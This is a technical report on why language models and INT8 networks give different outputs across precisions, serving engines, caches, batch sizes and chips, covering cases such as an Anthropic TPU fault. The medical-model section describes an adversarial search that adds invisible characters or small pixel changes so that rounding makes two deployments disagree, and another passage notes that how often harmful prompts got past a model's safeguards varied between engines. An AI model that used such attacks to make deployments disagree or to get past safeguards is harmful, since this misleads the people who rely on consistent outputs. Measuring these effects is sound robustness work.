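### One changed token changes the rest

Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so after a flip the two runs are continuing different texts. A solution that begins "I know" may then use a different method from one that begins "I have", even if both runs compute every later step without rounding error.

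If each token has a chance p of flipping, and flips are independent, the chance of at least one flip in n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.1%, this gives about 10% for 100 tokens, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.99% for 10,000. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, routinely produce thousands of tokens.

Real flips cluster where tokens are nearly tied, so they are not independent. One text may contain no near-ties and come out the same everywhere, while another may diverge within a few words. The rate also depends on the setting. Patodiya's table has 65 flips in 9,045 positions, or about 0.7% per token, which is about seven times the assumed rate.

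Many token flips are harmless, since replacing "the" with "that" may not change the final answer. The risk is greater for an agent, a model that calls software tools in a loop, because a changed token can alter a tool call, and the result of that call becomes part of the next input.

### Twelve configurations, three number formats

Yuan and colleagues measured how much rounding differences change a model's answers when the weights, prompts and serving program (vLLM) stay the same. They used 12 configurations, combining two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They ran four models with 7 to 8 billion weights each on five sets of maths and programming problems, using greedy decoding in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The table shows results for one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on AIME'24 (30 problems from a US maths competition) and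 MATH500 (500 maths problems).

| Measure across the 12 configurations | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME'24 | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 0 |
| Standard deviation of accuracy, MATH500 | 1.04 points | 1.12 points | 0.12 points |
| Average standard deviation of answer length, AIME'24 | 9,190 tokens | 5,990 tokens | 0 |
| MATH500 problems where the text differed | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
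| Average position of the first difference, MATH500 | token 65 | token 395 | token 1,826 |

The paper's abstract reports "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a difference of 9,000 tokens in length. Both figures are standard deviations, so the gap between the best and worst configurations can be larger. Across the six A100 configurations, BF16 accuracy on AIME'24 ranged from 36.7% to 53.3%, or 11 to 16 of the 30 problems.

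In FP32, each of those six configurations solved 13 problems. That is slightly fewer than the BF16 average of 13.7, so FP32 made the score repeatable but not higher. On the hardest programming set, 24% of the problems still produced different text in at least one FP32 configuration. The paper gives two figures for FP32 divergence on MATH500, 2.2% in the main text and 5.8% in the appendix.

FP16 uses no more memory than BF16, but its rounding steps are eight times finer. Before the texts diverged, the probability of the top token typically varied across configurations by about 0.4 percentage points in BF16 and 0.07 in FP16. FP16 therefore postponed the first difference but rarely prevented it in long answers. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16, which makes it too demanding for most services. LayerCast, a less demanding variant from the same paper, is one of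 the methods for getting the same answers from different builds.

The two models that do not write long chains of reasoning gave steadier results. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a standard deviation of 1.7 points on AIME'24 in BF16, and its answer lengths varied by about 200 tokens. Shorter answers have fewer tokens where a rounding difference can change the model's choice. Yuan and colleagues also found that the top two tokens were often very close in probability in the reasoning models.

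When a model samples its tokens at random, researchers usually average several answers per problem, and the number format matters less. With 16 sampled answers to each AIME'24 problem, the reasoning model's average score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six configurations in BF16 and 1.2 points in FP32. With 64 answers, the standard deviation was 0.4 points in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32. These spreads are no larger than random sampling alone would produce.

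### Batch size and other users' requests

A hosted model can give two different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab, rejects a common explanation, that parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive. A language model's computation typically contains no such additions, and its kernels usually return the same bits each time they receive the same batch.

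The size of the batch, however, depends on how many other people are using the server. When the matrix has more rows, a kernel may split a sum into a different number of segments, which changes the rounding (see the previous section). No information leaks from one user's request to another's, but the number of requests affects the last digits of everyone's results. This also happens on CPUs and TPUs, according to a passage from the article that the software developer Simon Willison quotes.

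Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs (summarized in zhu-weijie, 2025). When they switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add the terms for each request in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

Matrix multiplication, attention and a normalisation step that rescales each layer's values all needed new kernels. For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is to compile one kernel configuration and use it for every shape. This is slower because the kernel can no longer adapt to the shape, and with only a few requests it may leave part of the chip idle. According to lecture slides from UNC Charlotte, the loss of speed is about 20% compared with cuBLAS.

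The slowdown for a complete model is larger. In timings that mbgsec (2025) extracted from the article, a job that took 26 seconds with vLLM's normal kernels took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. After an improvement to the attention kernel, it took 42 seconds, about 62% longer than normal. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a version built into SGLang, another serving program. Patodiya points out that SGLang's timings were made with its prefix cache switched off, so they don't measure the slowdown on a server that normally relies on that cache.

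Batch-invariant kernels make a server's answers independent of its load. They do not by themselves ensure that two chips give the same results, because tensor cores of different generations can return different bits even when they run the same kernel.

### Different serving programs, same weights

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five popular serving programs, or inference engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama), against Hugging Face's transformers library, which many researchers use. They ran five models on four benchmarks with the same FP16 weights, one H100, greedy decoding and one request at a time. The largest gap was 16.6 points, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

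Most of that gap came from default settings, not rounding. Ollama and LMDeploy added an extra start-of-text token to the prompt. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty by default, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared and so interferes with step-by-step calculations. Pape and colleagues corrected one default at a time.

| Engine and setting | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.47% |
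| Ollama, defaults | 61.87% |
| Ollama, extra token removed | 69.22% |
| Ollama, repetition penalty off | 73.54% |
| LMDeploy, defaults | 73.54% |
| LMDeploy, extra token removed | 78.24% |

vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp scored between 78.24% and 78.32%. With LMDeploy corrected, every engine except Ollama was within 0.23 points of the reference. An engineer who sees a gap of several points between two engines should therefore compare the exact input tokens and the decoding settings before blaming floating-point arithmetic.

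The choice of GPU mattered much less in this test. When Pape and colleagues repeated the GSM8K runs for two models on an L40 instead of an H100, no engine's score changed by more than one point.

Numerical effects were larger on GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, but they went in both directions. Switching off prefix caching raised the same model's score by 3.54 points (seven questions) in Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 points in llama.cpp. The rule for breaking exact ties between token scores, which are common when a 16-bit format stores the scores, also changed the results. PyTorch picks the tied token with the lowest number, while LMDeploy's kernel picks whichever one a parallel search returns. Changing LMDeploy to follow PyTorch's rule reduced its correct answers by seven.

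The engines also differed on a safety test, where the share of harmful prompts that got past the DeepSeek model's safeguards varied by 8.9 percentage points. Pape and colleagues traced causes only on GSM8K and GPQA, so it is unclear how much of this variation comes from the faulty defaults.

Pape and colleagues found that, of 2,257 papers that ran language models locally and released no code, only 36% named the inference engine. *Attention to Detail* (2026) also reports that benchmark accuracy changed with vLLM options that are meant to leave the output unchanged, but notes that the change could be due to chance.

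### Cached prefixes

Prefix caching lets a server reuse stored intermediate values, called keys and values, when a new request begins with text the server has already processed. It is especially useful for agents, which resend the whole conversation at every step. In Patodiya's tests, it cut the average time per request from 0.87 to 0.29 seconds.

Stored keys and values may differ slightly from recomputed ones because the server can use different kernels and reduction orders to compute them. It computes them one token at a time while the model generates text, but processes many tokens together when that text is part of a new prompt.

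Patodiya ran 80 tool-use tasks, each with about ten requests, on one type of GPU, with greedy decoding and no other traffic. With caching off, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability in all ten configurations. With caching on, between 36% and 91% of the tasks diverged from the uncached run, depending on the model, engine and weight format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that turning on the cache in vLLM changed the text in 51.5% of cases for Qwen3 8B, 41.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 30.0% for Mistral 7B.

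Quantization made the effect stronger in llama.cpp. For Qwen2.5 7B, caching changed 37.4% of the tasks with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with 4-bit weights. Near-ties were about equally common in both formats, but the cache moved the margins several times further in the 4-bit build. When Patodiya stored the same 4-bit weight values in a 16-bit file and ran them through the 16-bit kernels, the share fell to 33.4%. So llama.cpp's kernels for quantized weights caused most of the increase, rather than the rounded weights themselves. These kernels round intermediate values to 8 bits, which may turn a tiny difference into a whole 8-bit step.

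Earlier requests can also change an answer. llama.cpp has a second cache that stores whole conversations and is on by default. Two consecutive runs of the 4-bit build differed in 31 of 80 tasks with this cache on and in one task with it off. When Patodiya restored the cache to a known state before each request, the outputs repeated exactly. A record of an inference target therefore has to include the cache settings, and repeating a particular answer may also require restoring the cache's state.

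### Medical models on several GPUs

In *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a hospital's supplier evaluates a model on one device and then serves it on several. They asked HuatuoGPT2 7B, a medical language model, ordinary questions on a standard single-device setup and on two GPUs with the DeepSpeed framework.

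| Question set | Questions with different output |
|---|---|
| MedQA, US questions | 3,571 of 14,369 (24.9%) |
| MedQA, Chinese questions | 8,838 of 34,253 (25.8%) |
| webMedQA | 7,517 of 16,407 (45.8%) |

These rates are high but hard to interpret. The framework changed along with the number of GPUs, so a difference in defaults, like those in Ollama, could be part of the cause. The paper gives no noise floor for these runs and does not report which of the two outputs was correct.

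Its results for medical images measure how often an attacker could exploit rounding differences. For each image, a search program looked for a small change to the pixels that left the single-device answer correct but made the multi-GPU answer wrong. It succeeded for 21% to 43% of the images with image-only models and for 32% to 98% with models that combine images and text. Ordinary scans would produce far fewer disagreements.

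The text version of the search directly uses the margin condition. It adds invisible characters to a multiple-choice question to narrow the gap between the scores of the top two answers until rounding makes the two systems give different answers. With DeepSpeed, it succeeded on every question for three of the four models.

Running only the most sensitive parts of the image models in higher precision reduced the search's average success rate from 56% to 21%. The improvement was much smaller for Qwen2.5-VL 7B on vLLM, where the rate fell from 93% to 86%.

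### A token-selection fault at Anthropic

Every score in the pure rounding cases above was valid under the rules of its number format. But a difference in precision can also become a fault, as Anthropic found with Google's TPU chips. The company serves its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and TPUs, according to InfoQ.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that in December 2024 the company found its TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, which is the token greedy decoding should pick. The cause was mixed precision. The model calculated its probabilities in BF16, but the TPU ran some later steps in FP32, so two steps could differ on which token was most probable. Engineers added a workaround.

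On August 25, 2025, a change to the token-selection code triggered the compiler bug mentioned in the first section. The bug affected approximate top-k, which saves time by finding the highest-scoring tokens without an exact search. *A postmortem of three recent issues* confirms that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and reports that it probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic rolled back the change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12. Its engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too as a precaution. They then replaced the approximate operation with an exact one at higher precision.

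Two other faults, a routing error and a wrong setting on some TPU servers, overlapped with this one. Each produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the user reports hard to interpret. A large margin does not protect against a fault that drops tokens. The condition assumes that scores move by at most d, but the program cannot choose a token it has dropped, however far ahead that token was.

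### What average scores hide and exaggerate

Average accuracy can stay almost the same while many answers change, because gains and losses cancel, as with the drone questions in the first section. Patodiya's largest single-request test used 500 GSM8K problems and a 4-bit build of Qwen2.5 7B. Caching changed the text of 227 answers, but only 12 of them changed between right and wrong. Nine became correct and three became wrong, which raised the score from 453 to 459. Across all builds tested this way, caching produced no detectable change in average accuracy.

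Pape and colleagues also found that the share of changed answers was often larger than the change in accuracy, and that some settings changed individual answers without changing the score.

Averages can also exaggerate the harm, especially on small tests. The standard deviation of 9.15 points that Yuan and colleagues found comes from a test of only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. If every problem were a separate coin toss in each configuration, the standard deviation would be 9.1 points, so the measured spread is about the most that independent changes in single answers could produce. Across the six A100 configurations alone, the standard deviation was 5.4 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the text differed for almost every problem, but the standard deviation of accuracy was only about one point.

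None of these numerical effects consistently made a model worse. The large one-sided losses came from an extra token, a repetition penalty and a faulty token-selection step, all of which engineers can correct. Ordinary rounding mostly changes which borderline questions a model gets right. Readers can tell these two situations apart if a test report lists the result for each question on both inference targets, but not if it gives only two average scores.

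## Integer inference on different chips

The differences between chips described so far arise mostly from rounding during long floating-point sums. Integer addition doesn't round, so the long sums in a network quantized to 8-bit integers (INT8) come out the same on most chips. But each layer then converts its sums to a smaller format for the next layer. That conversion involves rounding, and kernels do it in different ways. Two recent studies of INT8 networks on ARM chips reach opposite conclusions about whether the outputs match.

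### One INT8 layer, step by step

As an example, one output of a small layer is computed from three inputs. The inputs are the integers 5, 3 and −2 with a scale of 0.1, so they represent 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2. The weights are 4, 3 and 2 with a scale of 0.05. The output has a scale of 0.01, and all zero-points are 0.

1. The kernel multiplies each input by its weight, which gives 20, 9 and −4.
2. It adds the products in a 32-bit integer, called the accumulator, and gets 25.
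3. It rescales the sum. One unit of the sum is worth 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or half an output step, so the kernel multiplies 25 by 0.5 and gets 12.5.
4. It rounds the result to a whole number and clips it to the range of the output, −128 to 127.

In general, the output is

q_out = round(M × sum) + z_out, with M = (input scale × weight scale) / output scale,

where z_out is the output's zero-point. Steps 3 and 4 are the requantization. M is rarely as convenient as 0.5, so an integer-only kernel stores it as a whole number and a count of bits by which to shift the product right.

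Kernels for language models often multiply the integer sum by the two scales in FP32 and store the result in BF16 instead. The program then quantizes that result again before the next layer.

### Why the order of addition no longer matters

A signed 8-bit integer lies between −128 and 127, so a product of two of them is at most 16,384 in size. The accumulator can hold values up to 2,147,483,647. A sum of K products therefore cannot overflow if

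K × 16,384 ≤ 2,147,483,647, or K ≤ 131,071.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs, the largest possible total is about 67 million, or 1/32 of the limit of a signed 32-bit accumulator. Every partial sum is therefore exact, so a kernel can split the sum into 4 or 16 segments without changing the total. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra give the maximum number of inputs as 131,072, which is one too many if both the inputs and the weights can be −128, though the networks they tested have far fewer inputs per layer.

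If a sum overflows, most processors wrap around, so the number after the largest positive value is the most negative one. The total is then wrong, but it is the same whatever order the numbers are added in. On a processor that saturates, meaning it replaces any value beyond the limit with the limit itself, the total can depend on the order, as the x86 example below shows.

### Where rounding comes back

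The example layer produced 12.5, which is exactly halfway between two integers. Common rules treat such ties differently.

| Rule | 12.5 becomes | −12.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ties away from zero | 13 | −13 |
| Ties to the even number | 12 | −12 |
| Ties upward | 13 | −12 |
| No rounding, only a right shift | 12 | −13 |

All four are in use. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes a program that rounds ties away from zero. *AIChipBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that design chips, includes a requantization circuit that rounds ties to the even number. ARM's rounding shift instruction rounds ties upward, so a kernel that needs another rule has to add correcting steps.

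Results can differ even when the correct value is not an exact tie. Suppose the correct value is 12.3, and a kernel calculates it by multiplying to get 24.6 and then halving. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 12. If it also rounds after multiplying, it gets 25, halves that to 12.5, and ends with 13 if it rounds ties away from zero.

One step in an 8-bit format is about 0.4% of the full range, far more than a typical FP32 rounding error. If two chips round a single tie differently, the next layer can therefore receive a larger difference than it would from a reordered FP32 sum.

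Leaving out rounding during requantization introduces a systematic error. A plain right shift always rounds down, so its outputs are on average about half a step too low, and this bias can build up from layer to layer. In *ZTA-Q*, Li, Kumar M and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of the requantization circuit in an image-recognition accelerator they built on a programmable chip. On 1,000 images, MobileNetV2 (a small image classifier) scored 72.0% in TensorFlow Lite, the reference software, but 67.0% on the version without rounding.

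With rounding in both the multiplication and the shift, accuracy recovered to 71.0%. On the full ImageNet validation set, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the accelerator's accuracy was within 0.04 percentage points of TensorFlow Lite's. The two still gave different answers on some images, because a one-point gap on 1,000 images means at least ten answers changed.

In layers that apply their scales in floating point, the order of the multiplications matters. To see this, keep only two significant decimal digits:

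(25 × 0.14) × 0.16 = 3.5 × 0.16 = 0.56

25 × (0.14 × 0.16) → 25 × 0.022 = 0.55

FP32 keeps far more digits, so the gap is much smaller, but it can still occasionally change the stored BF16 value by one step.

Using integers is therefore not enough to get identical results on different chips. Karim argues that a program must also fix the width of every integer, the treatment of overflow, the rounding rule and the sequence of operations. Karim's program does all of this, uses finer integers than INT8, and replaces functions such as exponentials with integer tables. It produced bit-identical scores for Qwen2.5 0.5B on an Apple ARM chip and an AMD x86 chip.

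### x86 instructions that saturate

Some x86 processors can get the sum itself wrong. Intel's *Nuances of int8 Computations*, a guide to the company's oneDNN library, describes an instruction, VPMADDUBSW, that multiplies unsigned 8-bit inputs by signed 8-bit weights and adds the products in pairs. Each pair's sum must fit in a signed 16-bit integer, which holds at most 32,767. The sum 255 × 127 + 255 × 127 should be 64,770, but the instruction returns 32,767.

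The total then depends on which products share a pair. Take four products: 32,385, 32,385, −32,385 and 0. Their exact sum is 32,385.

(32,385 + 32,385) + (−32,385 + 0) → 32,767 − 32,385 = 382

(32,385 − 32,385) + (32,385 + 0) → 0 + 32,385 = 32,385

The instruction needs one unsigned input, so when both are signed, oneDNN adds 128 to one of them and subtracts the effect afterwards. This can make the error worse. In one of Intel's examples, the correct answer is 32,258 and the program returns 255.

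Newer Intel processors have an instruction, VPDPBUSD, that adds four products directly into a 32-bit accumulator and always gives the exact result. Engineers call this feature VNNI or DL Boost. Older processors can compute the exact sum with other instructions, but at half the speed.

The usual workarounds change the numbers that go into the sum. An engineer can restrict the weights to 7 bits, which keeps every pair in range. For convolutions with signed inputs, oneDNN halves the weights on the older processors and rescales the result later. A weight of 127 becomes 63.5, which must be rounded to an integer, so the same INT8 file effectively runs with slightly different weights on two generations of Intel chip.

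Quantization tools reflect these differences. With the command in Hugging Face's *optimum-onnx documentation*, the engineer chooses a target, such as ARM64, AVX2 (an x86 instruction set) or AVX-512 with VNNI, or supplies a custom configuration. An engineer can therefore make several INT8 builds from one reference model.

ARM chips avoid saturation. Those with dot-product instructions add four products directly into a 32-bit accumulator. On older ones, kernels in the XNNPACK library briefly hold the sum of two products in 16 bits, but the library limits weights to between −127 and 127. The largest possible sum is therefore 2 × 128 × 127 = 32,512, which is below the signed 16-bit maximum of 32,767.

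### One kernel swapped on one GPU

In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen (2026) tested whether two INT8 kernels with exact sums are interchangeable. The test used one NVIDIA RTX 4090, one version of vLLM, and INT8 builds of the language models Qwen3 1.7B and 8B. Chen generated text by greedy decoding and changed only one setting, which replaced a kernel from NVIDIA's CUTLASS library with one written in Triton.

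The two kernels never produced the same text in tests of 8 and 64 texts with the smaller model and 16 with the larger. With the smaller model, each kernel reproduced all 8 of its own texts exactly after a restart, so random variation did not cause the differences, at least for that model.

The accumulator computes the sums in these models exactly. The deepest layers add 12,288 products, far below the overflow limit, and the largest sum Chen observed was 2,374,517, which FP32 can hold exactly. If both kernels receive the same integers, they can therefore differ only when they apply the scales and round.

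To check this, Chen recorded the integer inputs of every INT8 layer and ran both kernels on them. With the original scales, some outputs differed between the kernels in almost every layer, but never by more than one BF16 step. Chen then replaced the scales with powers of two. Multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent, so the order of the multiplications no longer matters.

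| What matched between the two kernels | Original scales | Power-of-two scales |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, Qwen3 1.7B | 8 of 196 | 196 of 196 |
| Layers, Qwen3 8B | 10 of 252 | 252 of 252 |
| Generated texts, Qwen3 1.7B | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Generated texts, Qwen3 8B | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

With the original scales, about five outputs per million differed. The smaller model's INT8 layers compute 573,440 outputs for each token, so about three change per token before the effects spread. Chen ran both kernels on the same text, so that one changed token could not cause others, and their top tokens differed at 769 of 16,384 positions (4.7%), mostly where the margin was small.

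As the sums grew from 512 to 32,768 terms, the share of outputs on which two FP8 kernels disagreed rose from 8% to 53%. The share for INT8 stayed below eight per million, with no visible trend. Only 18 INT8 outputs differed in total, too few to rule out a modest trend, but the gap between INT8 and FP8 is too large to be chance.

Two programs can produce different text even when their INT8 kernels match. With power-of-two scales, SGLang and vLLM still agreed on only one text of eight, because attention and other parts of the model remain in floating point. Chen's first power-of-two models were useful only for diagnosis, since the new scales no longer fitted the old integer weights. In a follow-up, *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026), Chen requantized the weights and kept the kernels matching with little loss of quality. Chen also found that a check with a tolerance of one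 BF16 step misses most of the rounding faults deliberately added to a kernel.

### The same INT8 file on several chips

In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) of the Korea Automotive Technology Institute tested different physical chips. Shin quantized the image classifier ResNet-50 once and stored the scales in the model file. Every target in the table ran that file, or a build made from it, on the same 1,000 images.

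| Targets compared | Same top answer in FP32 | Same top answer in INT8 |
|---|---|---|
| ARM Cortex-A78AE and Cortex-A76 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ARM Cortex-A53 and Cortex-A76 | 1,000 | 965 |
| ARM Cortex-A53 and Intel Core i9 | 1,000 | 961 |
| ARM Cortex-A76 and Intel Core i9 | 1,000 | 958 |
| NVIDIA Jetson GPU and ARM Cortex-A78AE | 1,000 | 961 |

Shin concludes that two chips agree when they run the same integer kernel and disagree on about 4% of images when they run different ones, whether or not one is a GPU. If a car ran one model on two different chips as a safety check, that rate would mean the chips regularly disagreed even when both were working correctly.

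In Shin's experiment, INT8 decisions were less portable across chips than FP32 decisions. The paper calls the FP32 predictions "bit-identical", but its test checks only top answers, which can match even when the bits of every output differ. So neither the FP32 result nor the perfect INT8 score for the two ARM chips in the first row shows that the chips produced identical outputs.

Most of the 39 flips between the GPU and the A78AE would not have shown up in a comparison of accuracy. Shin describes the flips as neutral overall, although the GPU scored 76.2% and the A78AE 75.0%.

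The kernel explanation is plausible but rests on limited evidence. Only one pair shared a kernel, and Shin did not inspect the code or the accumulators. The ARM and Intel processors also ran three versions of ONNX Runtime: 1.17.1 on the A53, 1.23.2 on the A78AE and the Intel chip, and 1.28.0 on the A76.

The table rules out the version as the cause of the difference between the ARM and Intel chips. The A78AE and A76 gave the same answer on every image, so the Intel chip must also have disagreed with the A78AE on 42 images, even though both ran the same version. The same reasoning doesn't work for the A53, because it was the only chip on version 1.17.1.

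Shin also tried rounding each scale to a power of two on the Intel and A76 pair. Agreement fell from 958 images to 919 with rounding to the nearest power, and to 869 with rounding up. This is consistent with Chen's result because Chen's layers end in BF16, where multiplying by a power of two is exact, while Shin's end in 8-bit integers, where the kernel still has to round a value like 12.5.

It is less clear why agreement fell. Shin attributes the drop to the coarser scales, which enlarge each disagreement, and argues that ties are not the cause because the number of near-ties barely changed. But with a power-of-two M, two chips that had the same exact sums could differ only in how they round, so either their rounding differs or some of their sums do.

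Saturation on the Intel processor could make the sums differ, but it is not a convincing explanation on its own, and it could not explain the gap between the two ARM chips. The Intel processor lacks VNNI, and according to ONNX Runtime's quantization guide, the runtime's kernels for unsigned inputs and signed weights can saturate on such processors. But Shin's zero-points are all 0, which suggests signed inputs, and according to a note on a change to ONNX Runtime's code, signed inputs with signed weights had used a generic routine. Agreement also fell furthest when the scales were rounded up, which makes the integers smaller and should have reduced saturation.

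### Accelerators that impose their own quantization

Shin could not carry out the same comparison on two dedicated AI accelerators, because neither accepted the scales in the file.

Qualcomm's Hexagon accelerator ran the file without an error message but ignored the file's quantization scales. Accuracy fell from about 75% to 0.5%, although the same file scored 75.3% on an x86 processor. When Qualcomm's own tool quantized the model instead, accuracy was 73.5% and inference was faster.

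The compiler for DEEPX's DX-M1 accelerator failed with an error, but when given the FP32 model, it chose its own scales and produced a build that reached 76.6%. That build gave the same top answer as an A76 processor on 939 of 1,000 images. The two builds used different kernels, scales and calibration images, so the agreement between them cannot isolate the effect of the chip.

The DEEPX error stops a team from shipping a broken build, while the Qualcomm failure could go unnoticed until someone checks accuracy on the device. In both cases, the vendor's tool creates a new build with its own scales, and test results for the team's INT8 file do not apply to that build.

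Two tools can also implement the same quantization plan very differently. Shin tried to quantize only the image network in DETR, an object detector that combines an image network with a transformer. With ONNX Runtime's quantizer, the model's detection score fell from 0.42 to 0.27. DEEPX's compiler quantized slightly more of the model, yet the score stayed at 0.44. The test sets differed, but not enough to explain the gap.

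Shin attributes it to calibration. ONNX Runtime set each range from the most extreme value observed, so one outlier could make every quantization step in that range coarser. DEEPX used a moving average instead. DEEPX's compiler also left most of the transformer on the host processor in FP32, so this build ran on two kinds of chip.

### ARM chips with bit-identical outputs

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra used bitwise comparisons and reached the opposite conclusion for ARM processors. Their main evidence comes from running MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2 in TensorFlow Lite with the XNNPACK library on a Cortex-A76 and a Cortex-A72. Only the A76 has dot-product instructions, so the library should use different kernels on the two processors. The timings support this, since ResNet50V2 ran about five times as fast in INT8 as in FP32 on the A76 but no faster on the A72.

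All final outputs were bit-identical on 500 images per network. For 50 of those images, the researchers also compared every intermediate result they could read out, 109 for MobileNetV2 and 156 for ResNet50V2. All of these results matched, including 32-bit sums.

Exact sums alone do not guarantee matching outputs, because the two kernels could still have requantized equal sums differently. The outputs matched, so XNNPACK's kernels also rounded alike on these inputs. This result covers one library on two chips and does not show that any two ARM kernels will agree.

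A smaller test supports the same conclusion. The small classifier from the first section gave bit-identical INT8 outputs on the A76 with XNNPACK and with ONNX Runtime's default backend, although the two backends use separately written kernels. Its FP32 outputs had all changed with the backend.

The paper is less convincing on x86. It attributes the differences that Schlögl and colleagues found between x86 chips to 16-bit saturation, but those experiments used floating-point networks, which integer saturation cannot affect. The paper also bases its account of x86 on documentation rather than on tests of an x86 chip.

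### The clash over the Cortex-A53 and A76

The two studies conflict directly on only one pair of processors, the A53 and A76. Shin found that 35 of 1,000 answers differed between them, while Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found no differing bits. Apart from these processors, their experiments had little in common.

| | Shin | Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-50 | Small classifier with five weight layers |
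| Images | 1,000 from ImageNet | 1,000 from CIFAR-10, which has tiny images |
| ONNX Runtime on the A53 | 1.17.1 | 1.26 |
| ONNX Runtime on the A76 | 1.28.0 | 1.21 |
| Input zero-point | 0 | −128 |
| INT8 speed on the A53 | 1.65 times slower than FP32 | About 1.3 times faster than FP32 |
| What the researchers compared | Top answers | Output bits |
| INT8 result | 965 of 1,000 agree | 1,000 of 1,000 agree |

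The conflict might come from differences between the networks. It cannot come from the choice of measure, because identical bits would guarantee identical answers. ResNet-50 repeatedly adds the outputs of two branches, and an INT8 kernel must first convert both to a common scale, which adds rounding. The small classifier has no such additions. ResNet50V2 has them and its results still matched, but on an A76 and an A72 with different software.

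The kernels might also explain it. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra concluded that the ONNX Runtime package they used has no kernels tailored to particular ARM chips. If so, their A53 and A76 may have run the same code, and the agreement would fit Shin's rule. In Shin's tests, INT8 made the A76 1.83 times faster but the A53 slower, which suggests that those tests used chip-specific kernels.

The software version remains a third possible explanation. Shin points out that FP32 answers matched across all three versions, and that the A78AE and A76 agreed in INT8 even though they ran different versions. But the INT8 code could still have changed between versions 1.17.1 and 1.23.2, which would have affected only the A53's results.

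A few runs could separate these explanations. Running Shin's ResNet-50 file on one A53 under both 1.17.1 and 1.28.0 would isolate the effect of the version. If the answers changed, the 35 flips would be weak evidence of a hardware effect. If they didn't, the next step would be to run one version on both chips, record which kernels ran, and find the first intermediate value that differs.

If the two processors produce different 32-bit sums from the same integers, at least one kernel does not add exactly. If the sums match but the 8-bit values differ, requantization is the likely cause. Running the small classifier on the same two boards would then show whether the choice of network matters. Until someone runs these tests, a team that uses both processors cannot rely on either study and has to compare the outputs of its own INT8 build on both.

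## Decisions changed by conversion and quantization

The chip comparisons in the previous section start from a finished INT8 file. Converting the FP32 network to that file also changes some decisions. Engineers usually measure the new build's accuracy on a test set and accept the build if its accuracy is close to the reference model's.

Comparing accuracy before and after conversion can miss many changed decisions. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted the image classifier ResNet 50 to INT8 with ONNX Runtime's documented settings and compared it with the FP32 original on 7,854 images. Accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points, a net loss of 12 correct answers, but the top answer changed on about 320 images (4.07%).

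| Change from the FP32 model to the INT8 build | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer became right | 102 |
| Right answer became wrong | 114 |
| One wrong answer replaced another | about 104 |

Accuracy depends only on the difference between the first two rows, so the third has no effect on it.

The loss of 12 images is also too small to show that INT8 made the model worse. If each of the 216 images in the first two rows had been equally likely to change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the net change would have had a standard deviation of about 15 images (the square root of 216).

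### Why gains and losses nearly balance

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced flips, or changed answers, as a measure for compressed large language models. Earlier work on the smaller model BERT had used a similar measure called label loyalty. They compared 16-bit models with six kinds of quantized build on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by at most 2 points, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one 8-bit method, which left the intermediate values in 16 bits, produced almost no flips.

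Their definition of a flip is narrower than the one used here because it leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including those changes would raise their multiple-choice figures by roughly 20% to 40%.

The balance between gains and losses is surprising, because on a question with four options, a right answer can become wrong in three ways but a wrong answer can become right in only one. Dutta and colleagues explain that models tend to have larger margins when they are right, which makes their right answers harder to change. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, one 4-bit method changed 5.0% of Llama 2 70B's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

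If the reference model gets 600 of 1,000 test questions right, these rates mean that about 30 right answers become wrong and about 53 wrong answers change. If the new answers were random picks from the other three options, about 18 would be right, and accuracy would fall by 1.2 points. The share that become right is usually higher than a third, because the options are not equally likely. If half of the 53 became right, accuracy would fall by only 0.4 points. How much the gains offset the losses therefore depends on the model and the test.

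Many tests are also too small to detect a real loss. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, adapt a standard formula for the smallest accuracy change that a test of m questions can reliably detect. It is at most about

2.8 × √(ρ / m),

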